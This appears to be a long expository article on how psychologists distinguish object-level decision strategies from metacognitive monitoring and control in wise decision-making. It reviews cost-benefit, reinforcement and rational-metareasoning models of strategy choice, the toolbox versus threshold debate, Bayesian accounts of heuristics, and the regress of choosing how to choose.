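# Object-level strategies and metacognitive control in theories of wise decision-making

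## The distinction between object-level strategies and metacognitive control

Several psychologists who study wise decision-making distinguish two levels of thought. At the object level, a person uses strategies that produce an answer to the problem, such as a rule of thumb, a story about how events will unfold, or a formal calculation. At the metacognitive level, the person manages those strategies by choosing among them, gathering the information they require, and checking whether their answers make sense. Wisdom researchers borrowed these terms from memory research to explain what wise people do well.

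*Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2026), an opinion article, describes an invented case in which Daphne, a world-class cardiologist, does not understand a patient's symptoms. A junior colleague knows the patient's history better than she does. She could follow the maxim "trust your judgment" and go with her own reading of the case, or follow "trust knowledgeable experts" and go with her colleague's. Both are object-level strategies, and neither maxim includes guidance on when to drop it for the other. When Daphne recognises that her usual methods are not working on this patient and decides to consult, she is exercising metacognitive control because she is thinking about her own strategies.

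### Monitoring and control

The developmental psychologist John Flavell introduced the word "metacognition" in the early 1970s, according to Georghiades (2004), building on his earlier term "metamemory". In a 1979 article, Flavell defined it as knowledge and cognition about cognitive phenomena. This broad definition includes both knowing that one is bad with names and rereading a paragraph one did not understand.

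Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, split cognitive processes into an object level and a meta level, terms they took from David Hilbert and Rudolf Carnap. The meta level contains a model of the object level, for instance a mental simulation of it, because steering a changing process towards a goal requires some model of that process. In control, information flows down from the meta level to start, continue or end an activity at the object level. In monitoring, information flows up from the object level and updates the meta level's model. Nelson and Narens compare control to speaking into a telephone handset and monitoring to listening. They treat monitoring as a logically separate component because someone who only speaks learns nothing about the other end of the line.

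The relation is also one-way, since the meta level has a model of the object level but the object level has no model of the meta level. Nelson and Narens give examples of arrangements that don't qualify. A time traveller who is not allowed to affect history has monitoring without control. Two department chairmen who discuss their departments exchange information as equals, so neither is "meta" to the other. By the same reasoning, Daphne's colleague is not part of her meta level, however much she relies on him, because he supplies another answer about the patient and she decides how much weight to give it.

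Nelson and Narens's standard example is a student who has to learn a list of items for a test and can choose how long to spend on each. She first sets a target, the "norm of study", for how well she needs to know each item now, allowing for what she expects to forget before the test. She also judges in advance which items will be hard. She then studies an item and judges how well she has learned it, which is monitoring. If the judged level has reached the norm, she stops, which is control. If it has not, she gives the item more time and picks a way of learning it, such as repetition or a mental picture, from what Nelson and Narens call a metacognitive library. The library holds her estimates of how fast each strategy works for each kind of item, and they liken it to Flavell's concept of metacognitive knowledge. She applies the strategy, judges again, and repeats this until she reaches the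 norm.

A learner can follow this cycle and still do badly, because control decisions are based on monitoring, which can be inaccurate. In a 1988 experiment by Nelson and Leonesio, participants were told to study each item until they were sure they would get it right on the coming test, but they then recalled 49% of the items. Each item had only one study trial, and Nelson and Narens leave open whether people do better over several. They suggest that one reason for such misjudgments is that learners still have a just-studied item in short-term memory and mistake this for lasting knowledge. Preliminary results suggested that waiting a little before judging reduces this error.

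In an earlier experiment, from 1976, people saw pairs of numbers and words once, then compared the pairs by how likely they were to recognise the answers later. Their judgments were very consistent but barely predicted what they went on to recognise. Nelson and Narens at first likened this to a fun-house mirror, which gives a reliable but false image. They eventually concluded that the pairs had never entered long-term memory firmly enough for anyone to monitor them. A person's steady confidence alone is therefore weak evidence that the upward flow is accurate. Nelson and Narens treat introspective reports as data to be explained, much as an optician might study a telescope's distortions instead of looking through it.

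Later work challenged the rule that connects the two flows in the study example. Under that rule, learners work to close the gap between current and desired mastery, so they should spend the most time on the items with the largest gap. Metcalfe and Kornell (2005) call this the discrepancy reduction model and cite Nelson and Narens among its sources. They argue that it appears unable to account for newer data, and they propose a different account of how learners allocate study time. This dispute is about how people use their judgments of learning and does not challenge the division into levels and flows. Koriat (2019), in *Confidence judgments*, still described the framework as influential.

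### From word lists to decisions

In their work on wisdom, Johnson and colleagues keep Nelson and Narens's two levels but replace learning and remembering with decision strategies at the object level. They define object-level strategies as those people use to produce potential solutions to specific problems or tasks. These include heuristics, narratives and analytic procedures. Metacognitive strategies, by contrast, are those people use to manage other strategies, especially object-level ones. People do this by seeking the inputs a strategy requires, resolving conflicts between strategies, and monitoring whether the outcome is plausible. Daphne, for example, has to resolve a conflict between her two maxims. If she had decided to rely on her own judgment but lacked a test result, she would have needed to seek an input.

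Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024) wrote "task-level" in a draft of the article, then changed it to "object-level" in the revision (2025) and the published text. Both terms refer to the same strategies.

In the study cycle, choosing a strategy is one act of control alongside starting, continuing and stopping, but Johnson and colleagues make it central to their account of decisions. The student will also find out from her test whether she judged her learning correctly, whereas many of the decisions for which people want wisdom provide no such clear feedback. Willa, another of the article's invented characters, has children who are arguing bitterly about money, and she has no correct answer to check her advice against.

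### Problems that resist analysis

Johnson and colleagues say that wisdom serves to solve intractable problems, by which they mean problems that do not lend themselves to analytic techniques such as optimization. Computer scientists use "intractable" more narrowly, for problems whose solution would take too much computation. That is only one of the seven kinds in the article:

- **Incommensurable values.** The things at stake cannot go on a single scale. Willa has to weigh money against her children's relationship as siblings.
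- **Transformative choices.** The outcome changes the preferences by which the person would judge it. A couple deciding whether to have a first child may care about different things once they are parents.
- **Radical uncertainty.** Nobody can list all the possible outcomes or assign them probabilities in a principled way. Ron, a political consultant, has to plan for an election that his candidate could lose for reasons he has not yet thought of.
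- **Chaos.** Small differences in starting conditions grow into large differences later, as with the weather on a particular day two months from now.
- **Nonstationarity.** The underlying process changes over time, so that past frequencies mislead. A shopkeeper orders stock from last year's sales figures while her customers' tastes are shifting.
- **Novelty**, or in the article's term an "out-of-distribution" situation. The case lies far beyond the person's experience or available data, as Daphne's patient does for her.
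- **Computational explosion.** A best answer exists, but finding it would take infeasible resources. No computer can settle the best first move in chess by following every possible game to its end.

The first two kinds arise from what a person wants, the next four from what the person can predict, and the last from the work of calculating. A single problem can be of several kinds at once. For example, the couple face a transformative choice, and they probably also have to weigh career against family without a common unit. Novelty depends on who is deciding, so the patient who puzzles Daphne is less novel to the colleague who knows the history.

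A person facing an intractable problem can still use strategies. Willa can follow a maxim about putting family first, and Ron can imagine how a defeat might come about. An optimizer with a well-defined goal, known probabilities and enough computing power could in principle calculate the best course. An intractable problem lacks at least one of these, so the person has several plausible strategies and no calculation to rank them.

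### Why this is not fast versus slow thinking

The distinction between object level and meta level divides mental processes by what they do, which is either to produce an answer to the problem or to manage the strategies that produce answers. Dual-process theories, such as the contrast between fast and slow thinking that Daniel Kahneman popularised as System 1 and System 2, divide them by how they run, either quickly and automatically or slowly and with effort. Both fast and slow processes occur at each level, so the two levels do not map onto System 1 and System 2.

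Johnson and colleagues define a heuristic in their glossary as a strategy that produces a solution without a full analysis, typically from a subset of the available information. Speed is not part of the definition, although many people associate heuristics with fast thinking. A doctor who works slowly through a three-question checklist, aware that she is ignoring the rest of the file, is deliberately using a heuristic.

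Metacognition can be very quick. Nelson and Narens give the example of television quiz shows in which contestants must signal that they can answer before they have retrieved the answer. Judging whether one can recall a fact takes less time than recalling it, and people do it fairly accurately. This rapid judgment appears to determine whether they start searching their memory at all. Metacognition can also be slower than the process it controls. Someone trying to remember a name may consciously go through the alphabet, using each letter as a cue that sets off a fast, automatic search of memory.

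People can also switch strategies without deliberating. Schunn, Reder and colleagues (1997), in *To Calculate or Not to Calculate*, asked how people decide whether to retrieve the answer to a problem from memory or compute it. In two experiments, the decision depended on how familiar the problem was, not on whether people could retrieve an answer, so familiarity can evidently lead someone to search their memory for an answer that isn't there. The effect held even when people had become familiar with the problem 24 hours earlier.

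Spehn and Reder (2000) go further and conclude from the experimental evidence that strategy selection is most often unconscious. They add that strategy selection can either be called an unconscious metacognitive process or, if metacognition implies awareness, merely an implicit process. Johnson and colleagues' definition does not require awareness, so under it an unnoticed change of strategy can still belong to the second layer.

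Awareness does seem to matter in some tasks. *Awareness and working memory in strategy adaptivity* (Schunn, Lovett and Reder, 2001) reported three experiments on how people adjust their strategies when the base rates that determine a good choice change. Individual differences in adjustment correlated with awareness of the change but apparently not with working-memory capacity. This first correlation cannot show that noticing the change caused the adjustment, though a second experiment replicated the role of awareness. The sensible reading is that a switch of strategy may be automatic or deliberate depending on the task, and that the two-layer distinction allows for both.

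### The thesis

Several of these researchers hold that wisdom lies mainly in metacognitive control. Johnson and colleagues put this most bluntly in the 2024 draft, calling the work of finding the right inputs, checking results and resolving conflicts "the true business of wisdom". *Cultivating wisdom through metacognition*, a paper on decisions under radical uncertainty, argues that imitating admired people or relying on mental shortcuts and habits may help in some situations but often fails when a problem is ill-defined or a decision transformative. In *Navigating the Unknown*, a review of psychological research on wisdom, Grossmann and Weststrate say that candidate strategies come from a culture's "folk theories", meaning its proverbs, exemplars, narratives and standards of judgment. According to the review's preprint, perspectival metacognition regulates the selection among these strategies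 to suit the context. Perspectival metacognition is the capacity to recognise the limits of one's knowledge, coordinate viewpoints, and keep track of uncertainty and change.

Object-level strategies are still necessary under this thesis, since a person without any would have nothing to manage. Johnson and colleagues define wisdom as comprising both object-level and metacognitive strategies. They also note that most models of wisdom treat concern for others and the common good as central, so wisdom involves more than metacognition. They claim that metacognition contributes more to wisdom than object-level strategies do. This implies that among people who know roughly the same maxims, stories and methods, the wiser ones will be those who better judge which of them fits the case at hand, what information it needs, and when to distrust its answer.

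## Models of how people choose among strategies

Psychologists have several explanations for how a person comes to use one strategy rather than another. She may weigh the effort a strategy takes against its accuracy. She may repeat whatever has worked before. Or she may learn to predict, from the features of a new problem, how well each strategy would work and how much effort it would take. Researchers have tested these explanations mostly on gambles, investments and arithmetic, where they can count the right answers.

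### Weighing effort against accuracy

In 1978, Lee Roy Beach and Terence Mitchell proposed that people select a decision strategy by a cost-benefit analysis. Rieskamp (2008), in *The importance of learning when making inferences*, sets out their rule in words. A strategy has some probability *p* of leading to a correct solution, which brings a gain *G*. Otherwise it leads to a worse outcome, *L*. It also has a cost *C*, such as time or mental effort. The person picks the strategy with the highest net benefit:

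net benefit = *p* × *G* + (1 − *p*) × *L* − *C*

Beach and Mitchell assumed that strategies that take more time and effort are more likely to lead to the right decision. If so, a person should work harder when a mistake would have serious consequences and use a quick strategy when it would not.

Payne, Bettman and Johnson tested this idea in 1988, first by simulating various strategies on many choice problems. No single heuristic did well in all conditions, but under time limits several were clearly more accurate than a normative procedure, probably because someone who runs out of time during a full calculation has to answer from an incomplete one. They developed this into their effort-accuracy framework in *Deciding how to decide*, a chapter of their 1993 book *The Adaptive Decision Maker*.

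The researchers then checked whether people switch strategies in the same way. *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2017) describes one of these experiments. Participants chose among gambles that paid between nothing and $9.99, depending on which of several outcomes occurred. They had 15 seconds for some problems and unlimited time for others. In some problems one outcome was far more likely than the rest, and in others all were about equally likely. Participants had to click on a payoff or probability to see it, so the researchers could record what they looked at and for how long.

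Two strategies show why the probabilities matter. The weighted-additive strategy multiplies each payoff by its probability, adds the products, and picks the gamble with the highest total. The lexicographic heuristic compares only the payoffs for the most probable outcome, unless they are tied. Suppose gamble A pays $8, $2 or $3 and gamble B pays $5, $6 or $6, depending on which of three outcomes occurs. If the probabilities are 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, A is worth $6.85 on average and B $5.20, so the heuristic correctly picks A after one comparison. If they are 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, the heuristic still picks A, even though A is now worth $4.37 on average and B $5.66.

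As the framework predicts, participants focused more on the most probable outcome when it was much more likely than the others, and also when they were short of time. They got no feedback on how their choices turned out, so they must have already had some sense of when a shortcut is safe.

People adapt less well when a situation makes conflicting demands. In *When time is money*, two experiments replaced the deadline with a cost for each moment spent deciding. Participants mostly coped, but under this pressure those told to emphasise accuracy had lower expected payoffs than those told to save effort. Presumably the extra thinking cost the first group more than it earned them.

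These results show that people act roughly as if they were weighing costs and benefits, but not that they actually do so. Rieskamp points out that a person would have to compare money, accuracy, time and effort on a common scale, and would need a strategy for making that comparison. Lieder and Griffiths add that a complete analysis would usually take much longer than using the most accurate strategy. Many researchers therefore looked for a simpler mechanism.

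### Learning from reward

Rieskamp and Otto (2006), in *SSL*, proposed that people learn which strategies work by using them. In their theory, strategy selection learning, a person has an expectancy for each strategy, which is a positive number that reflects how well she expects it to do. She chooses each strategy with a probability equal to its share of the total:

probability of strategy *i* = expectancy of *i* ÷ sum of all expectancies

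After using a strategy, she adds the payoff to its expectancy and leaves the others unchanged.

Suppose a student has two strategies, A and B, which both start at 10, so her probability of using either is 10/20, or 0.50. She tries A on the first problem and earns 5 points, so A rises to 15 and her probability of using it next is 15/25, or 0.60. On the second problem she happens to use B and earns 1 point, so B rises to 11 and her probability of using A falls to 15/26, or about 0.58.

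A's probability has fallen slightly even though B did worse than A, because any positive payoff strengthens the strategy that produced it. If B had lost a point, A's probability would have risen to 15/24, or about 0.63. Higher starting values slow learning. If both strategies had started at 100, the same two payoffs would have raised A's probability only to 105/206, barely above one half.

Rieskamp and Otto tested the theory on people who made 168 choices between investments, with feedback after each one. For some participants, the most reliable attribute always outweighed the others combined. This favours take-the-best, a heuristic that decides by the most reliable attribute on which the options differ. For other participants, less reliable attributes could together outweigh it, which favours the weighted-additive strategy. Over the course of the choices, the first group's decisions agreed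 with take-the-best increasingly often, and the second group's decreasingly often.

Rieskamp later reanalysed an experiment by Newell, Weston and Shanks in which people who learn from reward should behave differently from people who weigh costs in advance. Twenty-four participants repeatedly guessed which of two shares would do better. Before each guess they could buy up to six pieces of information at 1 penny each, and they earned 7 pence if they were right. Buying all six therefore left at most 1 penny per guess, while guessing blindly earned 3.5 pence on average. Anyone who weighed costs in advance should have used a frugal strategy from the start.

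By Rieskamp's estimate, 14 of the 24 participants initially leaned towards the weighted-additive strategy, and preferences shifted over the course of the experiment. His model gave participants' actual choices an average probability of 0.71, where guessing would give 0.5. These results count against the idea that people work out costs and benefits before they begin, but they are not decisive, because participants did not know at first how reliable each piece of information was, and buying information was one way to find out. Rieskamp also cautions that nobody can observe a strategy directly. When a strategy fits someone's choices, it is an interpretation to say that she used it, and a model without separate strategies might fit those choices better.

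Because expectancies accumulate, the theory also implies that an experienced person will be slow to change. If the student used A a hundred times and earned 5 points each time, A would stand at 510 and B at 10. If A then stopped earning anything, she would still use it about 98% of the time, and B would need a hundred wins of 5 points to catch up. Rieskamp used the theory to explain why people in a study by Bröder and Schiffer adapted only slowly when the environment changed. The shopkeeper would likewise be slow to change her orders as her customers' tastes shifted, because her old orders had succeeded.

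### Predicting gain and cost for each problem

Through strategy selection learning, a person learns which strategy works best on average, but the theory's formulas don't include information about the particular problem she faces. Lieder and Griffiths argue that people do use information about the problem, and they explain how by adapting rational metareasoning, a theory from computer science. They return to costs and benefits, but in their model people learn from experience to estimate these quickly.

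The central quantity is the value of computation, meaning what a person can expect to gain from a strategy on a given problem, minus the cost of the time it takes:

value of computation = expected gain − cost of time × expected time

Suppose a correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong answer earns nothing. A quick strategy is right 75% of the time and takes 2 seconds, while a thorough one is right 85% of the time and takes 8 seconds.

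| Cost of time (points per second) | Quick strategy | Thorough strategy | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.5 − 0.2 = 7.3 | 8.5 − 0.8 = 7.7 | Thorough |
| 0.3 | 7.5 − 0.6 = 6.9 | 8.5 − 2.4 = 6.1 | Quick |

The thorough strategy gains one extra point but takes six more seconds, so it is the better choice only when people could earn less than one sixth of a point per second elsewhere. Someone who could earn points faster elsewhere loses more by spending extra time on a problem, so the better choice can change even if neither strategy's accuracy does. In the model, people estimate how much their time is worth from how much they have been earning.

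In Lieder and Griffiths's model, a person facing a new problem uses visible features of the problem to predict how much she would gain from a strategy and how long it would take. For a gamble, these features might be the number of options, the probability of the most likely outcome and the range of payoffs. Each prediction is a weighted sum of the features. After using the strategy, she compares the predictions with what happened and revises the weights.

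She also has to try strategies she knows little about, or she might never discover a better one. The model does this by Thompson sampling. For each strategy, she randomly draws one set of weights from those her experience makes plausible, then uses the strategy with the best predicted result. An unfamiliar strategy has a wide range of plausible weights, so its predicted result is sometimes the best and she tries it.

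In *Learning to select computations*, Lieder, Callaway and colleagues (2017) note that optimal metareasoning is computationally intractable, so choosing how to think can lead to the same computational explosion as choosing the first move in chess. They therefore propose a way to learn an approximation for single steps of thought instead of whole strategies. It relies on the fact that another step of thinking is worth at least what it would bring if the person had to act immediately afterwards, and at most what perfect information would bring.

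### Tests against rival models

Lieder and Griffiths compared their model with strategy selection learning, RELACS and SCADS. Strategy selection learning and RELACS both learn how well each strategy does on average. SCADS, which Shrager and Siegler developed to explain children's arithmetic, learns links between strategies and types of problem, but someone has to supply the types.

In one experiment, 100 people learned two ways to sort a list of numbers. Cocktail sort is fast when the list is short or nearly in order, and merge sort is better for long lists that are nearly in reverse order. After 11 practice trials, participants said which method they would use on new lists. They chose merge sort for 82% of the long, nearly reversed lists, but for only 30% of the long lists that were nearly in order and 27% of the short ones.

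Of the participants, 83% chose merge sort more often where it was better. In simulations, rational metareasoning did so 70.5% of the time. The best version of SCADS reached 59%, using categories that the researchers had tailored to the experiment, and strategy selection learning and RELACS failed to reproduce the pattern. Cocktail sort had been faster on most of the practice lists, so a learner who tracked only averages would keep using it where it was slow. Lieder and Griffiths had picked this design from many simulated ones partly because the models made different predictions for it. The result is good evidence that people can choose strategies by the features of a problem, but it does not show how often they do so in ordinary life.

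Lieder and Griffiths also ran their model on the 1988 gambling experiment. Time pressure raised its predicted use of fast heuristics by about 30%, and unequal probabilities raised it by about 44%, in line with what the participants had done. SCADS settled on one strategy and hardly changed. Because the participants had received no feedback, Lieder and Griffiths had to train their model beforehand, using ten examples of each of 144 types of problem, all with known payoffs. The simulation shows that this much practice would be enough to produce the behaviour, but it doesn't show how the participants had acquired their experience.

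Two further experiments tested whether people learn how much to think. In one, the best policy was to skip most gambles and choose at random among those where every payoff was good. The share of problems on which participants looked at any payoff fell from 37% to 19%, and they earned more per second. In the other, small gambles were at first hardly worth the time and then became the only way to win points. The share of these gambles that participants engaged with rose from 49% to 59%, and they looked up more information. Boredom could also have caused the fall in the first experiment, but it would not explain this rise. In both experiments, people changed somewhat less than the model predicted.

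A fourth experiment mixed the two kinds of investment problem that Rieskamp and Otto had kept apart. Each participant made 100 loan decisions. Take-the-best was right in half of them and the weighted-additive strategy in the other half, and the two always disagreed, so anyone who used only one would have scored 50%. Participants' choices agreed with the right strategy 76% of the time, improving from 70% in the first ten trials to 80% in the last ten. In simulations, rational metareasoning stayed above 60%, while all three competing models fell to chance.

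Participants were already right 73% of the time on the first trial, before any feedback, which makes this result less conclusive than it looks. They may have known beforehand when each strategy works, or used a single strategy that handles both kinds of problem. Lieder and Griffiths acknowledge the second possibility and say the experiment is not definitive by itself.

Lieder and Griffiths's model did worse than strategy selection learning on Rieskamp and Otto's own data. Strategy selection learning fitted the changes in people's choices with less than half the error (a mean squared error of 0.0018 against 0.0043), and it also did better on a measure that penalises extra parameters. Lieder and Griffiths respond that the comparison assumes people had only two strategies, and that their model would probably fit better with more. A simpler reason to expect this result is that each participant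 in that experiment met only problems that favoured the same strategy, so attending to each problem's features brought no benefit.

Rational metareasoning and SCADS modeled children's addition about equally well. Both reproduced children's gradual shift from counting on their fingers to recalling answers from memory.

In these comparisons, when the same strategy keeps working, learning from average reward explains people's choices well and needs fewer assumptions. But when the right strategy changes from one problem to the next, as is more often the case for someone who wants to choose wisely, people do better than that kind of learning allows, so they must be using information about the individual problem.

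### What people monitor while they reason

Besides learning from results, the person gets signals while she is still thinking. Ackerman and Thompson's 2017 work on meta-reasoning applies Nelson and Narens's two flows to reasoning. It concerns how people monitor their thinking and control where they put their mental effort. Chuprov, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, summarise this research and describe several such signals, called metacognitive cues. One is the feeling of rightness, an intuition that the answer one has just reached is correct. Another is the feeling of knowing.

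A cue such as a feeling of confidence can affect what a person does next. Someone who adds up a bill in her head and feels sure of the total will probably stop there. If the total feels wrong, she may add it again more slowly or reach for a calculator. The cue is itself a heuristic and can mislead her. It helps her decide whether to continue only to the extent that she is more confident in right answers than in wrong ones, a difference researchers call sensitivity.

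Models of strategy choice also include such cues. In Lieder and Griffiths's simulation of addition, a child chooses a strategy based on the two numbers in a problem and how strongly they are linked in memory to the best-known answer. She has reason to try recall if the link is strong and to count if it is weak. Similarly, Schunn and colleagues found that people decide whether to search their memory based on how familiar a problem is. If the simulated child tries recall, she reports an answer only if its link is stronger than a confidence criterion, and she gives up after ten failed attempts. Monitoring thus affects both which strategy she chooses and when she stops using it.

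Conway-Smith (2026), in *Metacognitive Skill Learning*, asks how monitoring and control themselves improve with practice. He proposes that people begin with explicit instructions to themselves and gradually turn them into automatic routines. A new investor might at first have to remind herself to check whether one attribute outweighs the rest, and later make the check without noticing. The theory includes computer models and predictions to test, but it does not show which account of strategy choice is correct. He also uses "metacognitive control" more narrowly than the wisdom researchers do, to mean regulating thought as an end in itself. By that definition, picking the faster way to sort a list in order to finish sooner would count only as cognitive control.

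### The need for feedback or a known payoff

All of these models require a person to know how well an answer turned out, or at least what it would be worth. Participants in the 1988 experiment did not need feedback because the payoffs and probabilities were available on the screen. In strategy selection learning, the person adds a payoff to an expectancy after each attempt. In rational metareasoning, the person compares their predictions with the gain they received and revises them.

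Willa, whose children are arguing about money, has no such figure. If she learned only by strategy selection learning, she would have nothing to add to either of two competing maxims and would keep choosing between them by her initial preference. Under rational metareasoning, if she cannot predict which maxim would lead to better advice, their expected gains are equal and they differ only in how long they take to apply. She should then follow the quicker one, which few people would call wise.

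Other intractable problems cause less trouble. A chess player cannot calculate the best first move, but she finds out whether she won, so she can learn which ways of thinking about a position tend to work. Ron, the political consultant, gets a result only once per election, and he cannot tell from a defeat which of his many judgments was wrong. Participants in Rieskamp and Otto's experiment, by contrast, got feedback on each of their 168 choices. The couple deciding whether to have a child will eventually see how things turn out, but their preferences may have changed by the time they judge the result.

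Rational metareasoning can help explain how people choose strategies for unfamiliar problems. In the addition simulation, the model practised on sums with numbers up to 5 and was then tested on much larger ones, such as 4 + 25. It mostly picked the most efficient strategy, counting up from the larger number, because the same features were useful for the larger sums. Daphne might likewise recognise something in her puzzling patient that has previously meant she should consult a colleague. But Lieder and Griffiths chose the features for their model, and they say a complete theory would have to explain where people get them. With a patient like Daphne's, working out which features matter may be most of the difficulty.

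Willa can have the feeling of rightness even when no one can judge her advice, so she could use it to decide when to stop thinking or try another maxim. Without feedback, however, she has no easy way to find out whether her advice is any better when it feels right.

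## Whether the choice needs a separate controller

Strategy selection learning and rational metareasoning both assume that a person has several distinct strategies and that a separate process, the controller, picks one. Psychologists dispute whether people need a controller. A single adjustable process could produce behaviour that merely looks like switching between strategies. Memory and circumstances could leave a person with only one usable strategy, and an expert could see what to do without comparing anything. The idea of a controller also raises a logical worry, because the controller would seem to need its own strategy for choosing.

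### One adjustable process instead of many strategies

In 1999, Gerd Gigerenzer, Peter Todd and their research group proposed that the mind holds an "adaptive toolbox" of simple heuristics, each suited to a different kind of task. In *Re-visions of rationality*, Newell (2005) argued that there was little evidence that people used these heuristics when the toolbox was proposed, and that later experiments called for a different account. He preferred integrative models to a collection of heuristics. Such a model is like an adjustable spanner, a single tool that a mechanic widens or narrows to fit each bolt.

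Evidence accumulation models are the usual version of the view that people have a single adjustable strategy. An investor comparing two companies looks at information piece by piece and keeps a running total of the evidence for each. When one company's lead passes a threshold, she picks it. With a low threshold, she will often stop at the first informative item and appear to be using take-the-best. With a very high threshold, she will look at everything, as if she were using the weighted-additive strategy. Bröder and Newell (2008), in *Challenging some common beliefs*, therefore say that the two strategies can be viewed as endpoints of a continuum. They admit that the data they reviewed could not settle whether people switch strategies or shift a threshold, since either description can be recast as the other.

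The two accounts make different predictions about when people stop looking for information. In *Toolbox or adjustable spanner?*, Söllner and Bröder (2016) ran three experiments in which participants saw half of a table of information from the start and could uncover the rest. They varied how strongly the visible half favoured one option. On the toolbox account, people stop when their strategy's stopping rule is met. Someone using take-the-best, for instance, needs only one item that separates the options, however strongly the other items support it. On the threshold account, people should be more likely to stop without uncovering anything when the visible evidence is stronger.

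The results favoured the threshold. Söllner (2015), in *Contrasting frameworks of multi-attribute decision making*, reports that participants stopped immediately more often when the level of evidence was higher, which the toolbox account did not predict for these displays. A threshold also described the stopping behaviour of most individual participants. In another of her experiments, participants saw valid information that anyone using a frugal strategy should have ignored, but they adjusted their choices, search and confidence in response to it.

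Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues (2019) reached the opposite conclusion in *Empirical comparison of the adjustable spanner and the adaptive toolbox models*. They built testable versions of both accounts and applied them to two experiments in which participants could see all the information at once. The toolbox version made better predictions, including for choices the researchers had not used to fit the models. Their simulations also indicated that choices alone rarely distinguish the two versions. These results may conflict less with the earlier experiments than they seem to, since Söllner and Bröder measured when people stop searching, and participants who can see everything have nothing to search for. People may well accumulate evidence to a threshold only when they have to look for it.

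Parallel constraint satisfaction is another candidate for a single process, alongside evidence accumulation. In this model, a network links each piece of information to the options it supports or opposes. Activation spreads back and forth through the links until the network settles, and the more active option is chosen. Forst and Glöckner (2026), in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, tested this model on 128 people who made 60 choices between two stocks, using predictions from four experts with known track records. The researchers told one group to decide quickly and intuitively and the other to take their time and reflect.

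The reflective group took longer per choice than the other group (9.2 seconds against 5.6) and agreed with the rational solution slightly more often (91% against 87%). Forst and Glöckner found no significant difference between the groups in which strategies fitted them best, though there should have been one if reflection had made people switch to step-by-step strategies. Across both groups, the network model fitted 59% of participants best, the weighted-additive strategy 28%, and simpler heuristics 13%. People also answered faster when the predictions agreed, which counts against step-by-step addition, because every problem contained the same number of predictions and adding them up should always take about the same time.

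This is good evidence that people can take longer to decide without changing strategy, but weaker evidence that they have no separate strategies. Every model in the comparison matched more than 80% of choices on average, so the classification depends heavily on decision times and confidence ratings. Söllner had also found that a network model no longer fitted most people once they had to search for some of the information.

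### Heuristics as limits of Bayesian inference

The single-process view also has mathematical support. Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, proved that two well-known heuristics are limiting cases of Bayesian inference, in which a learner combines data with a prior, meaning what she assumed before seeing the data. To predict which of two football teams will win, she weights cues such as league position and recent goals, estimating the weights from past matches. The tallying heuristic skips the estimation and counts how many cues favour each team.

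In the first of two models, the learner knows which way each cue points, since a higher league position will never count against a team. Her prior for each weight is a bell curve centred on zero, with the half on the wrong side cut off. The width of the curve is η, so a small η means a strong prior that holds the weights close to zero. As η shrinks, all the weights shrink too, but their ratios approach 1. If *w* is the weight of any cue, then

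expected value of *w*/η, given the data → ±√(2/π) as η → 0

with the sign set by the cue's known direction. Dividing every weight by η does not change which team has the higher total, and adding up equal weights is the same as counting cues. The model has become tallying. If η grows without limit instead, the prior loses its force and the model becomes a form of linear regression, in which better predictors weigh more.

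Suppose regression on past matches gives three cues the weights 3, 1 and 1. Germany leads on the first cue and England on the other two. Regression favours Germany by 3 to 2, and tallying favours England by 2 to 1. With a fairly strong prior, the weights might be in the ratio 1.5 to 1 to 1, which favours England by 2 to 1.5. The prediction flips when the first weight drops below the sum of the other two. An observer who knew only regression and tallying would report a change of strategy, although the learner had changed only the strength of her prior.

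Take-the-best requires the second model, in which the prior suppresses only information about how the cues overlap. When the prior is at its strongest, each cue's weight is proportional to 2*v* − 1, where *v* is the cue's validity, the share of its predictions that are right. This value is 0.6 for a cue that is right 80% of the time and zero for one that is right half the time. The learner then has to follow the strongest cue that separates the teams. If she counts the cues on each side instead, the same model with the same prior becomes tallying. The strength of the prior therefore cannot explain the difference between these two heuristics, and someone who uses both still has to change her decision rule.

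Parpart and colleagues also ran the models on 20 datasets that earlier researchers had used to show heuristics beating regression. Models with priors of intermediate strength predicted best on all 20. They conclude that a heuristic succeeds when its rigid assumptions roughly suit the environment, and that ignoring information is not an advantage in itself.

The proof covers which answers a procedure gives, not how a mind reaches them. Parpart and colleagues leave open whether the brain uses heuristics as approximations that take little computation or carries out an intermediate model that heuristics only resemble. If the brain carries out an intermediate model, something still has to set the strength of the prior, just as something has to set the threshold in an evidence accumulation model.

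### The regress of choosing how to choose

If setting a threshold or picking a strategy is itself a decision, a regress follows. Suppose a person makes every decision by using some strategy, and can use a strategy only after deciding to use it. Daphne, the cardiologist, then needs a strategy S₁ to decide about her patient. But she needs S₂ to decide on S₁, S₃ to decide on S₂, and so on without end. There is no decision she could make first, so she could never decide anything. Since people like Daphne do make decisions, at least one of the two suppositions is false.

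The philosopher Gilbert Ryle made an argument of this form famous in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He attacked the view that an act is intelligent only if the person has first considered, intelligently, how to do it. People can also consider well or badly, so on this view considering would need an earlier act of considering, and so on. Ryle concluded that people must be able to act intelligently without first thinking out what to do. Rieskamp makes the same form of objection to the cost-benefit approach, which he says faces an "infinite regress problem of strategy selection".

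Learned values are logically enough to stop the regress at S₁, because they let a person use a strategy without deciding to. In strategy selection learning, stored expectancies determine how likely the person is to use each strategy. The person does not weigh the strategies at that moment, just as someone who habitually takes the stairs does not consider the lift.

As a psychological account, the theory leaves more to explain. The expectancies need starting values, which the theory attributes to experience with similar situations. Rieskamp estimated people's initial preferences by fitting them to the choices people made, so his estimates measure those preferences but don't explain where they came from or how a person judges a new situation to be similar to an old one.

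People can also choose a strategy based on the features of a problem, as in Lieder and Griffiths's sorting experiment. This does not restart the regress, because if a feature brings a prediction to mind automatically, the person does not have to decide how to predict.

The automatic routines that Conway-Smith describes end the regress in a similar way. They consist of production rules, which pair a condition with an action, such as a doctor's rule "if a colleague knows the history better, ask him". Once the rule is automatic, the condition triggers the action, and the doctor no longer has to choose. The explicit instruction that the rule started from need not require an earlier choice either, because a teacher can supply it and a student can follow it without comparing it with any other.

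Stored control reduces flexibility. In Bröder and Schiffer's study, participants adapted slowly when the payoffs changed after 80 trials, and even a hint about the change helped only marginally. Their decisions also did not become slower after the change, although one would expect reconsidering to slow them down. Bröder and Newell suggest that people choose how to decide at the beginning of a task and then follow a routine.

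The regress therefore rules out only a mind that deliberates about every strategy before using it. A controller that relies mostly on habit and deliberates occasionally avoids the regress.

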